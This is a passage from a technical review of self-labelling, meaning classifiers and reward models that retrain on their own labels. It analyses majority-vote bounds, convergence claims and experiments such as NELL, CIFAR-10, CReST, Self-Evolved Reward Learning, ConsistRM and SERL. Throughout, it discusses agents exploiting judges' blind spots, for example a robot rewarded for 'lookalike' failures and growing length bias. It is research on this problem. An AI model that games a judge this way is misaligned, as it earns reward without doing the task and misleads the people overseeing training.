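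How the model turns probabilities into labels affects δ. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of indistinguishable photographs of health workers, two thirds of whom are nurses. A classifier that always picks the most likely label labels everyone a nurse, while one that samples labels from its probabilities preserves the two-thirds share. They also cite a conjecture that classifiers that fit their training data perfectly behave like the sampling classifier when they are uncertain.

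Suppose a group of images looks identical to the plug detector, and 75% of them show real insertions. Always choosing the most likely label marks every image a success, which overstates the success rate by 25 points. Drawing each label at random, with a 75% chance of "success", gets the rate right on average, but 37.5% of the individual labels are wrong instead of 25%. Calibration therefore preserves the average but can make individual labels less accurate. It also keeps the score for these images near 0.75 instead of pushing it towards 1, but the detector still cannot distinguish the rim from the socket.

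The bound also requires the inputs to come from the same distribution in every round. Taori and Hashimoto defend this assumption for a photo-tagging model because its tags are unlikely to influence which photographs people take. A success detector that relabels a fixed archive of videos meets the requirement, but one that trains a robot does not, because its scores influence which videos the robot produces. A δ measured on earlier rollouts may therefore be too small for later ones.

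### Majority votes

To find out when majority-vote labels are reliable, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a problem with two possible answers, where each independent rollout is right with probability p. They take a vote among an odd number m of rollouts and derive two bounds:

- if p ≥ ½ + γ, the label is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²);
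- if p ≤ ½ − γ, the label is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²).

The table compares these bounds for γ = 0.1 with the actual binomial probabilities.

| Rollouts | Wrong label, p = 0.6 | Upper bound | Wrong label, p = 0.4 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 98% | 60% | 2% |
| 9 | 27% | 84% | 73% | 16% |
| 33 | 12% | 52% | 88% | 48% |
| 101 | 2% | 13% | 98% | 87% |

As the number of rollouts grows, the vote becomes almost certain to pick the agent's more frequent answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The share of problems mislabeled therefore approaches the share that the agent usually answers wrongly. If that share is 30%, even a very large vote mislabels about 30% of the problems.

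The same paper's bound on the trained model's risk includes this label error as a separate term that does not shrink as the number of training pairs grows. Developers generally can't find the affected problems by looking at the votes, because a wrong answer with a large majority looks as dependable as a right one. The paper's proposed training method therefore addresses only chance variation in the vote and does not correct wrong majorities.

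With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without an absolute majority. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, define the margin Δ as the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most frequent wrong one. (This Δ has nothing to do with the distance between distributions.) For K possible answers and G independent rollouts they show that, if Δ > 0,

probability of a wrong label ≤ (K − 1) e^(−GΔ²/2).

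Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each. The margin is 0.2, and the bound on the probability that the vote picks a wrong answer is 41% for 100 rollouts and 1.8% for 256. The agent is right only 40% of the time, as in the unfavourable case in the table, but voting helps here because its mistakes are split among three answers. A success detector has only two possible verdicts, so all its mistakes on a given image are the same.

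Both results treat the agent as fixed while it votes. Training then rewards the winning answer, which should move p further above one half if it started above, and further below if it started below, much as rounding moved the scores in the worked example. The collapses researchers have observed in this type of training develop over many updates, and neither bound covers repeated updates.

### The convergence claim in Self-Evolved Reward Learning

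Huang and colleagues present two theorems in support of their self-labelling reward model. The first concerns the reward model alone. Its main assumptions are that the model's initial accuracy exceeds 50% and that, in every round, the labels that pass the confidence threshold are right with probability at least α, where α is also above 50%. They conclude that the model's accuracy never falls from one round to the next and converges to a value at least as high as the initial one.

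If accuracy never fell, convergence would follow easily, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The hard part is showing that a round of retraining does not lower accuracy. The proof contains no argument for this beyond the observations that training reduces the error on the selected data and reinforces predictions that are probably correct.

A small example shows why this is not enough. Suppose a reward model labels 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. It is confident about 500 of them and gets 350 of those right, or 70%. It gets 450 of the other 500 right. Retraining on only the confident labels can change how the model labels the other answers. If the new model keeps the confident labels but its accuracy on the other answers also falls to 70%, it gets only 700 right in all. This case is unusual, because confident labels are usually more accurate than average, but the assumptions allow it.

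The theorem's conclusion can also hold without offering any protection. Scores of 0.6 pass the 0.55 threshold of Huang and colleagues, so the plug judge would train on its lookalikes as successes. On a fixed first batch, its verdicts would be right 90% of the time both before and after retraining, which satisfies the theorem, even as its score for every lookalike rose towards 1. The second assumption also covers every future round. For a judge in a loop with an agent, this means assuming that most confident labels will stay right as both change, which is much of what a convergence theorem should prove.

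The second theorem in the paper concerns the language model that trains on the finished reward model. If the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most ε for every question and every answer, training reaches a policy whose value is within a constant times ε of the best one. Requiring a small ε is a strong assumption, because a single lookalike answer with a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 makes ε equal to 1, the full range of the reward, and the guarantee then rules nothing out. Assuming a small ε therefore means assuming that there are no serious lookalike failures, even among answers that the language model has not yet produced.

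The first theorem does not guarantee this condition. Huang and colleagues write that ε falls as the reward model improves over the rounds, but ε is a maximum, so better average accuracy need not reduce it. A reward model could judge 99.9% of a set of answers correctly and still have an ε of 1, and reinforcement learning would tend to find the answers it misjudges. The second proof also shows only that training reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement, and that point may not be close to the best policy.

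Huang and colleagues say of their method, in their discussion, that "a rigorous theoretical analysis of its effectiveness is still needed". Their experiments may show that the method works, but the theorems add little to that evidence. *How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?* (Zhang, 2022) proves that repeated self-training converges, with gains in speed and accuracy of the order of 1/√M for M unlabelled examples. That proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, whereas the reward models of Huang and colleagues have billions of parameters in many layers.

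## Experiments with classifiers that learn from their own labels

The theorems don't establish how often wrong self-labels persist in practice. The oldest experiments on this use classifiers that label a pool of images or web text and then retrain on those labels. No agent responds to the labels, so these experiments isolate the effect of retraining on the judge. In the image experiments, researchers can count the wrong self-labels exactly because they have true labels for the whole pool and hide them from the classifier. The work described here dates from 2005 to 2022. Later researchers have applied the same procedure to reward models and to language models that vote on their own answers, where the labels also affect what an agent learns.

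### Wrong labels on CIFAR-10

Arazo and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of equal size. They set aside 5,000 of its 50,000 training images for validation. In the hardest version of this test, they kept the labels for only 500 of the other 45,000.

The network first trains for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the labelled images alone. It then predicts class probabilities for every unlabelled image, and these become soft self-labels. The script records the network's new predictions during each later epoch and replaces the old self-labels with them at the end of that epoch. Soft self-labels left the judge unchanged in the plug example, but here the loss also penalises undecided predictions. This penalty pushes each prediction towards a single class, so a soft label of 0.6 can still move towards 1.

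The table gives the share of validation images that the network misclassified, for this naive method and for two remedies.

| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive self-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch of 100 | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Mixup and at least 16 labelled images | 13.68% | 6.90% |

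Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. If 70% of a blend comes from a picture labelled "ship" and 30% from one labelled "truck", the target is 0.7 for ship and 0.3 for truck. The script picks the proportions at random for each pair. Because most targets are mixtures, training rarely rewards full certainty, and the network cannot lower its loss much by memorising one wrong label. The script runs the network again on the unblended images to get the next self-labels.

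Mixup limits how certain the network becomes of a mistake, but the evidence about the right answer comes from the labelled images. With 16 labelled images per batch instead of about one, the network trains on each labelled image about 17 times as often as on each unlabelled one, which is close to the weight that corrections needed in the plug example. Raising the number to 64 increased the error to 19.40%, probably because the network saw the same 500 labelled images so often that it began to memorise them.

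To check that the remedies reduce confirmation bias in particular, Arazo and colleagues measured how certain the network was of its wrong predictions. For each misclassified image they computed

certainty = −(1/10) × (log h₁ + log h₂ + … + log h₁₀),

where h₁ to h₁₀ are the probabilities that the network gives to the ten classes, and then averaged over all misclassified images. The measure is 2.3 when every class gets 10%. It rises to 4.2 when one class gets 91% and each of the others 1%. Under naive self-labelling it increased sharply during training. Mixup lowered it, and with 500 labels the extra labelled images lowered it slightly further. This is direct evidence of growing certainty in mistakes, with one reservation. The set of misclassified images changes from epoch to epoch, so the average can rise partly because training corrects the doubtful cases and leaves the confident ones. Following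 the same images throughout would separate the two effects.

The combined remedy did not work well on every network. The 13.68% error came from a network with 13 layers. Wide ResNet-28-2 had an error of 29.50% with the same two remedies, and Arazo and colleagues found that it was fitting wrong self-labels while failing to learn the labelled images properly. Randomly switching off a tenth of its units during training (dropout) reduced the error to 14.14%, but switching off three tenths raised it to 30.56%.

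The penalties in the loss also needed balancing. When the penalty for unequal class shares had a weight of 0.1, raising the weight of the penalty for undecided predictions from 0.1 to 2 increased the error from 23% to 84%, even with both remedies in place. Guessing would give 90%. When the penalty for unequal class shares had a weight of 0.8, the same change raised the error only from 23.5% to 25.9%. The network with 84% error was probably putting most images into a few classes.

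The paper also reports an error of 43.64% for a network trained on the 500 labelled images alone. This is a test error for a network trained with dropout and additional changes to the images' colours, whereas the 52.44% is a validation error for a network trained without either. The two are not strictly comparable, so they do not establish that naive self-labelling was worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. Under the same conditions as the 43.64%, the full self-labelling method had a test error of 8.80%. Self-labels can therefore be very useful even when few true labels are available, provided that something limits how much the network fits its own mistakes.

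### The first self-labels

Self-labels are usually least accurate at the start, when the network has learned only from the few true labels. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, argue that much of the lasting damage happens then. Their first experiment trained a classifier with FlexMatch, an existing method that learns from confident self-labels, on points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The self-labels ended up almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labelled points per class, but much less accurate with only 2. After the first 25 of 200 iterations, training corrected few of the remaining errors.

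This suggests that early accuracy matters but does not show that timing does, so Wen and colleagues intervened at different times. They produced a second set of labels by clustering the points and added them to the network's own predictions for five epochs, either at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters of the training. The earlier they did this, the more the final accuracy improved. Timing itself may not explain all of this difference, because the clustering labels were mostly more accurate than the network's initial predictions and had less to add once the network had improved.

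An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the idea with only ten labelled images in total. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final accuracy over three runs.

| Choice of the ten labelled images | Without better starting labels | With better starting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% ± 13.0 | 68.0% ± 16.0 |
| Near the centres of clusters | 76.7% ± 5.3 | 83.0% ± 5.5 |

The better starting labels raised the average in both rows, but there were only three runs and they varied widely, so the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The choice of which ten images to label had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them, which ranked in the same order by the accuracy of the starting labels as by the accuracy of the trained network. In the worst case 37% of the starting labels were right and the network reached 32% accuracy, and in the best case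 the figures were 71% and 84%. With 40 labelled images the two rankings no longer matched. The accuracy of the starting labels therefore appears to determine the result when true labels are extremely scarce, and to matter less once there are a few per class.

Keeping even good starting labels until the end of training lowered the final accuracy, because by then the network's own predictions were more accurate than the labels. Wen and colleagues drop them after 7,000 of about a million iterations. A developer who starts a success detector with labels from a weak check must also decide when to drop them, since labels that help in the first round may later preserve mistakes that the detector could have corrected.

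### Rare classes

The choice of labelled images mattered partly because ten images may not include every class. The best selection rule covered 9.4 of the ten classes on average, while a simpler rule covered only 7.2. A related problem arises when every class has some labels but one class is far more common than another.

In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) created an uneven version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. They kept the true labels for a tenth of the images, which left about five labelled examples of the rarest class. They then trained a classifier with FixMatch, a method that learns from confident self-labels. Its recall (the share of a class's images that it recognises) was 98.5% for the most common class and 8.4% for the rarest. The classifier seldom used the rarest class's label, but its precision for that class (the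 share of images given that label that belong to the class) was 97.7%.

These figures come from a test set with 1,000 images of each class, which makes the rare label look more reliable than it would be in the unlabelled pool. They amount to 84 correct uses of the label and two wrong ones. The pool has only about 45 images of the rarest class and about 11,000 others. At the same rates the classifier would use the rare label correctly about four times and wrongly two or three times, a precision of roughly 60%. (In one run the recall on the pool was 22%, which would raise this estimate to about 80%.)

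Adding all the self-labelled images to the training set and retraining brought no improvement over many rounds. This is what one would expect if each new classifier inherits the old one's preference for common classes. Wei, Sohn and colleagues instead kept only some of the images. If the classes are numbered from the commonest, 1, to the rarest, L, and N_l is the number of labelled images in class l, the share they keep of the images labelled l is

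share kept = (N_(L+1−l) / N₁)^α.

The script keeps every image with the rarest label. With α = 1/3, it keeps 22% of the images with the most common label, choosing those the classifier is most confident about. In the run for which the paper reports every class, this raised recall for the rarest class from 7.2% to 47.9% and lowered it for the most common class from 98.7% to 97.7%. A second version, CReST+, also adjusts the predictions so that the overall class shares become more even from one round to the next. It raised recall for the rarest class to 70.8%, but recall for the most common class fell to 93.8%.

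With α = 1, the correction went too far and biased the classifier towards the classes it had previously predicted too rarely. Recall for the rarest class kept rising after the tenth round, from 55.0% to 71.1%, but seven of the other nine classes lost so much recall that average accuracy fell by 3 points.

The method requires the rare label to be reliable and the pool to have roughly the same class proportions as the labelled set. An agent's rollouts may violate both conditions. In the plug robot's first batch, successes are the rarer class, but a third of the rollouts that the judge would label "success" are lookalike failures. The rule would keep every rollout labelled "success" but, with α = 1/3, only 63% of those labelled "failure". After one agent update, successes are the majority. A script that still used the original proportions would continue to favour the label "success" and let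 in more false positives.

### Choosing self-labels without the classifier's confidence

Within each class, CReST still relies on the classifier's confidence to decide which images to keep. Much earlier, *Semi-Supervised Self-Training of Object Detection Models* (Rosenberg, Hebert and Schneiderman, 2005) compared rules for choosing which self-labelled examples to add to an existing object detector's training data. A measure defined independently of the detector worked much better than the detector's own confidence. Self-training could also match ordinary training on a much larger set of fully labelled images.

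This advantage has two plausible explanations. Like the thresholds discussed earlier, selecting by confidence cannot filter out the detector's confident mistakes. It also favours examples the detector already handles well, so even the correct labels teach the detector little and the training data may become less varied. A measure that does not use the detector can admit unfamiliar examples.

But an independent measure is useful only if it can detect the errors that the detector misses. For the plug robot, one could select images by their similarity to photographs of insertions that a person had labelled. Although this measure does not depend on the detector's weights, it would probably also select images of the plug on the rim, because they look like insertions. The force needed to pull the plug out would be a better measure.

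Adding a second source improved the precision of the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon University program that extracts facts from web pages and retrains its extractors on them. One extractor learns phrases such as "mayor of X", and another learns the layout of lists and tables. In slides for a talk on NELL, Mitchell (2010) compares the extractors after ten rounds on 200 million web pages. For statements about categories, such as which words name cities, the phrase extractor alone had a precision of 41% and the layout extractor alone 59%. When the two constrained each other during training, precision was 90%. For relations between two things, the gain over the better extractor was smaller, from 91% to 95%.

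### NELL's precision over 67 days

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, ran NELL for 67 days. They gave it 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL accepted a statement if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several components proposed it with lower confidence. Accepted statements became training data for the next round, and this version never removed one. The only regular human input was a few minutes of approving or rejecting inference rules after every ten rounds.

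Judges then checked 100 randomly chosen statements from each third of the run.

| Rounds | Statements accepted | Estimated precision | Implied number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Samples of 100 have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 90% to 57%. Carlson and colleagues say the figure fell because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led it to learn more mistakes. Only the second reason is confirmation bias, and the experiment does not show how much of the decline it caused. Even with correct training data throughout, NELL would have faced harder facts in later rounds.

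One chain of errors shows how the second cause worked. NELL correctly stored "cookies" as a baked good. The phrase extractor then found "cookies" in sentences about web browsers, learned the phrase "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods, and proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. Another component, which classifies words by their form, gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies". Because both components supported the label, NELL accepted it. The chain began with a true label, and the second component did not stop it because both had learned from the word "cookies".

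The decline was also very uneven. In samples of 25 statements per period, record labels stayed at 100%, whereas card games fell from 40% to 20%, then 0%. NELL accepted 584 card games in the first period and 2,472 in the last, many of them apparently strings of words from casino spam, while the number of new cities fell from 4,311 to 1,002. A category with a limited number of true members eventually runs out of them but can keep gaining false ones, so an unreliable category can take up a growing share of the training data.

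A later version of NELL, described in *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), can delete statements when its confidence in them falls, and it also learns from corrections by visitors to its website. By July 2017 it held about 117 million statements, only about 3% of them with high confidence.

They also report methods for estimating the accuracy of classifiers without any true labels. Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and their accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃ are all above one half. If a₁₂ is the rate at which the first two agree, then

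2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1),

and the other two pairs give similar equations. Solving the three together yields

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, for instance, the first classifier must be right 90% of the time. NELL's components do not make fully independent errors, so the researchers instead assumed that more independent errors are more probable. On 15 categories, the estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average.

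That is an impressive result for a method without labels, but it may not extend to lookalike failures, because agreement between judges is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they fail on different cases. If three plug detectors all accept the plug on the rim and make no other mistakes, they agree on every image, and the formula estimates each detector's accuracy at 100%.

### A pool that does not respond to the labels

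In the image experiments, the classifier's labels do not change the unlabelled pool. A truck mislabelled as a ship remains one picture among tens of thousands, whereas an agent rewarded for a failure that looks like success produces more such failures. Wei, Sohn and colleagues change how often each class enters the training set, but they still draw from a fixed collection. NELL is a partial exception because one of its extractors searches the web using statements that NELL has already accepted, so a wrong statement can bring in more pages of the kind that produced it. However, these searches only find pages that people wrote independently of NELL.

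The remedies may also be less dependable when a model is retrained on an agent's own rollouts than they appear with a fixed pool of images. Arazo and colleagues add labelled images to every batch, and these come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, but a robot's old true labels may not match its current failures. A fixed pool never loses the correctly labelled images that help to correct their neighbours, so these experiments cannot measure how an improving agent narrows the data.

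The damage in a full loop is not necessarily greater, since agent training can also make lookalikes rarer relative to successes, as it did under the frozen judge in the plug example. A modest change to the CIFAR-10 experiments could test for both effects. In each round, the script would draw unlabelled images with high scores for "ship" more often, as if an agent were learning to produce them. Ferbach and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an image generator, but they kept the classifier fixed.

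## Experiments with reward models that label their own training data

Reward models can learn from their own labels much as the image classifiers did. The pool consists of pairs of answers to a prompt, and each label records which answer is better. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the reference label, so guessing gives 50%. Most of these experiments keep the pool fixed, as with CIFAR-10, and involve an agent only at the end, if at all.

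### Self-Evolved Reward Learning, loop by loop

Huang and colleagues turned three language models into reward models. For each of four preference datasets, they trained a seed model on 15% of the labels and treated the remaining pairs as unlabelled. The reference labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, not from people. Each loop then has these steps.

1. The reward model gives every answer in the pool a probability of being good.
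2. The script looks for pairs with one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If it finds enough of them (600 for the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF), it selects these pairs.
3. If it finds too few, it selects pairs whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.
4. If there are too few of these as well, training of the reward model stops.
5. Otherwise the model retrains on the selected pairs, together with pairs selected earlier.

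For each pair the training loss is

loss = max(0, Δ − (score of the preferred answer − score of the other)),

where Δ is the desired gap and "preferred" means preferred by the model itself. A wrong label therefore pushes the two scores apart in the wrong direction, but the push ends once the gap reaches Δ. Under the log loss in the plug example it never quite ends.

The table gives the accuracy for each dataset, averaged over the three models.

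| Dataset | Seed model, 15% of labels | After self-labelling | Model trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summaries | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| StackOverflow | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

The self-labelling model beat the one trained on all labels in five of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On StackOverflow, which has by far the most data, the seed model was already close to the ceiling.

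The first loop raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, a little under half of the total gain on the first three datasets. The second loop used the same filter and added the least, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback. The third loop instead used pairs that differ by more than 0.3, and accuracy rose again, approaching or passing that of the full-data model.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weak second loop to too many similar, easy pairs, which would be narrowing rather than confirmation bias. The recovery in the third loop fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new filter also changes how reliable the labels are. A pair scored 0.56 and 0.44 passes the first filter with a gap of 0.12, while the second filter requires a gap of 0.3. The third loop may therefore have had fewer wrong labels as well as more varied pairs. The datasets contain true labels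 for the whole pool, so counting the wrong self-labels in each loop would distinguish the two explanations.

The choice of thresholds also hints at narrowing. The researchers tried three values for each threshold and kept the loosest every time. Stricter thresholds should have let in fewer errors, but they improved the model less consistently, perhaps because they left too few hard pairs.

Self-labels can apparently help even when human labels are plentiful. On HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B reached 71.8% with 60% of the human labels plus self-labels, and 70.5% with all the human labels. People mislabel some pairs, and a model that has learned the general pattern may label those better. This would be the favourable case from the theory, in which scattered errors have many correctly labelled neighbours.

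### Relabelling the whole pool

The slightly older method of He and colleagues discards its self-labels after every round. The model then labels the entire pool again, and the script combines the true labels with the new self-labels that pass the confidence threshold of 0.8. A mistaken label can therefore drop out if the model's confidence in it later falls below the threshold, whereas in Huang's method it stays in the training set.

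He et al. tested three models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Gemma 2B started with a quarter of the true labels and Llama 3 8B with a sixteenth. PairRM was already a reward model and received no new true labels.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
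| Llama 3 8B | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | not tested |

The averages never fell, but accuracy in some categories dropped sharply. Gemma's accuracy on reasoning fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round, then rose to 68.1% in the second. PairRM's accuracy on safety rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, but its accuracy on Chat Hard, a category of deliberately difficult conversations, fell from 53.3% to 43.2% and then 38.4%, before recovering to 43.0%. PairRM had started slightly better than guessing on these pairs, but now ranked the wrong answer first in most of them.

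The paper explains that the ordinary chat category favours long answers and Chat Hard favours short ones. Self-labelling may therefore have strengthened PairRM's existing preference for length, which would be confirmation bias in one category, hidden by a rising average score. However, the training pairs themselves may teach a preference for length, since Gemma scored only 37.5% on Chat Hard even when it trained on all the true labels.

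Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved. Gemma was underconfident after its initial training, especially in the middle of the range, but its confidence rose considerably over three rounds and came closer to its accuracy. Arazo and colleagues found the opposite with naive self-labelling of images, where the network became more confident in its mistakes. But a calibration curve averages over all pairs with similar scores. If a model is right about 90 of 100 pairs that it scores at 0.9, the curve looks perfect even if the ten mistakes are all of one kind that an agent could learn to produce.

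### Labels that depend on earlier labels

Both methods accept a label on the strength of a single score. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, instead look for agreement among repeated judgements and across training rounds. Their judge is a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. During training it judges each pair eight times. With −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second, the rule is

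label = sign of (average of the eight verdicts + average of the pair's earlier labels).

If the two averages cancel, the label is 0 and the pair gets no reward. Otherwise, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it contradicts it.

Suppose a pair has twice had the label +1, and now five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer. The current average of −0.25 and the earlier average of +1 sum to 0.75, so the label stays at +1. Even eight verdicts for the first answer would only bring the sum to zero, so no single round can reverse earlier labels that all agree. This protects a correct label from a temporary swing in the judge, but it makes an initial mistake equally hard to correct.

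Label accuracy nevertheless rose from 80.25% to 91.5% after 320 training steps. Some of this rise may be due to wrong labels becoming zeros, if the accuracy calculation excludes zeros. The table shows the resulting judges' average scores on five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| True labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority-vote labels | 69.5 | 71.7 |
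| Labels that include history | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| The same, plus a critique bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The last row shows the complete method, which gives a bonus of 0.1 to verdicts that match the label and whose critiques most resemble the judge's other critiques of the same pair. For both models, the complete method beats training on true labels, but that training had no such bonus. Without the bonus, the larger model does slightly worse with its own labels than with true ones, while the smaller model does half a point better.

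The ablations by Liang and colleagues, which removed one component at a time, are more informative about confirmation bias. Without the earlier labels, the 8B judge scored 70.4, below the untrained model. Without the current verdicts, it scored 72.3. Under the paper's formula, removing the current verdicts means every pair keeps its first label permanently, because the average of one repeated label is that label. Fixed labels therefore produced a better judge than labels that changed with the judge, by almost two points. One would expect this result if a retrained judge gradually corrupts its own labels, although the scores have no error bars.

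In another test, the researchers removed every pair whose self-label contradicted the human label and trained again. The average benchmark score went from 73.5 to 73.3. Wrong labels made up only about 9.5% of the data late in training, and the result suggests that they were not what limited this judge on these benchmarks. However, deleting a wrong label also removes a pair that the judge finds hard, so correcting the labels might have had a different effect. The result also cannot show how an agent would have exploited the wrong labels.

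Liang and colleagues present the method as free of human annotation. The reward uses no human labels, but they did use human labels to choose the data, discarding every pair that the starting model judged correctly in all eight attempts. A developer with an unlabelled pool could not select data this way.

They also tried basing the bonus on confidence instead of similarity, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the words in the critique. The 4B judge's average on two of the benchmarks dropped from 68.2 to about 65.4, below the 66.7 it reached without a bonus. The researchers attribute the drop to training that favours overconfident, wrong wording and makes the critiques more alike.

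### Judges that label fresh answers

In two methods from 2024, Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding language models, the same model writes answers and scores them, so its preferences change the answers it later has to label. According to *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the model rates each of its answers separately, and the ratings yield preference pairs for the next round of training. Meta-Rewarding trains the model both to answer and to judge, while Self-Rewarding does not train its judging directly.

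SERL replaces separate ratings with comparisons. For each prompt the model writes four answers and judges every pair of them four times, twice in each order, which makes 24 judgements. An answer's reward is its share of wins. A judgement earns 1 if its winner stands above its loser in the overall ranking, −1 if it stands below, and 0 if they tie. Comparisons prevent one kind of drift. Separate ratings could all creep upwards over time, but every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average share of wins is always one half. (A further adjustment for length, described below, changes this slightly.)

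Biases in the comparisons can still grow. Suppose one answer is longer but worse than another, and three of four judgements prefer it. If the overall ranking also puts it first, the three mistaken judgements earn 1 each and the correct one earns −1. Training then pushes the judge towards preferring the longer answer every time, just as hard self-labels pushed the lookalike score from 0.6 to 1.

Ou and colleagues built in two safeguards, and removing either one introduced a bias. The first swaps the order of the answers. Without it, the judge began to prefer whichever answer came second. The second safeguard counts only comparisons between answers whose lengths differ by less than about 20%, and gives more credit to shorter winners. Without it, summaries grew to an average of more than 1,000 tokens (word pieces) within a few iterations, instead of staying at about 600.

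The judge's growing preference for the answer shown second is better evidence of confirmation bias than the growth in answer length. The agent cannot control where its answer appears in the comparison, so it cannot exploit this preference. The preference most likely grew because the judge was trained on its own judgments, though the actor and judge share one network here, and training one role may alter the other. The growth in length is ambiguous because even a judge with a fixed preference for long answers would train the agent to write them.

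With both safeguards, the loop worked, at least over a short run. Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general questions, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. The table compares the variants.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| SERL | 59.9% |
| SERL without the judge's reward | 54.5% |
| SERL without the actor's reward | 51.5% |
| SERL without order swapping | 54.0% |
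| Self-Rewarding | 51.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.7% |

Rewarding the judge for agreeing with itself added more than five points, so self-consistency seems to have made the judge more useful on average, even though it can reinforce particular errors. The Self-Rewarding figure is lower than the untrained model's, but this is not a fair test of the original method, because Ou and colleagues removed the initial supervised training from both 2024 methods to keep out any external signal.

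The main gains appeared within 48 training steps. A bias may take much longer to build up, so these results are weak evidence about a loop that runs for months.

### Keeping old data or using only the latest

These designs also differ in which rounds they train on. Huang's method adds new pairs to earlier ones, while SERL learns only from its latest answers. When the agent is changing, keeping earlier data has opposite effects on narrowing and label error.

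Old data had this double effect in the plug example. Training the detector on the first three batches under the frozen judge, rather than only the third, raises the share of plain failures in its data from under 1% to 28%. But with hard self-labels, it also raises the share of lookalikes among the supposed successes from 18% to 23%.

To isolate the effect of narrowing, an experimenter could label all rollouts correctly and train two copies of a judge, one on the latest batch and one on an equal-sized sample from the pool. Since the two sets would be the same size and contain no wrong labels, a gap between the copies on a varied test panel would have to come from the choice of rollouts. Repeating the comparison with the judge's own labels would show whether errors in the older labels cancel the benefit of the older rollouts' variety.

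ConsistRM stores old labels for the same pairs, which makes the labels more stable but doesn't add new kinds of answers.

### From accuracy on held-out data to the agent's behaviour

Most of the evidence so far is reward models' accuracy on answers already written by people or other models. Two of the studies also trained agents, and in both the more accurate reward model produced the better agent. He and colleagues had the initial and self-trained versions of their Gemma reward model label the same data, then trained a basic Gemma 2B on each set of labels. GPT-4 rated the agent's conversations 1.41 before training, 1.76 after training on the initial version's labels, and 2.29 after training on the self-trained version's labels. Huang and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF and compared them on a benchmark of conversations. For Llama 3, where the full-data reward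 model was more accurate, the agent trained with the self-labelling reward model won 30% of its comparisons with the full-data agent and lost 36%. For Mistral, where the self-labelling reward model was more accurate, its agent won 19% and lost 14%.

Neither study put the reward model under much optimisation pressure. He and colleagues trained their agent in a single round on a fixed set of answers, and Huang and colleagues penalised theirs for moving far from its starting behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared their agents with the starting model and with agents trained using the full-data reward model, but not with agents trained using the seed reward model, so the effect of self-labelling alone on the agent remains unknown. They suggest letting the improved agent write new answers for the reward model to label, but did not try it because of the computation required.

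Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested judges under much greater pressure. The judges were process reward models, which score each step of a solution, in this case in mathematics. The researchers trained two of them from the same language model on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for every step, while the other used only the probabilities that the language model assigns to the marks "+" and "−" after each step.

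Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 at the first step, 0.8 at the second and 0.4 at the third. The possible positions of the first error then have these probabilities.

- First step: 0.1
- Second step: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Third step: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432
- No error: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288

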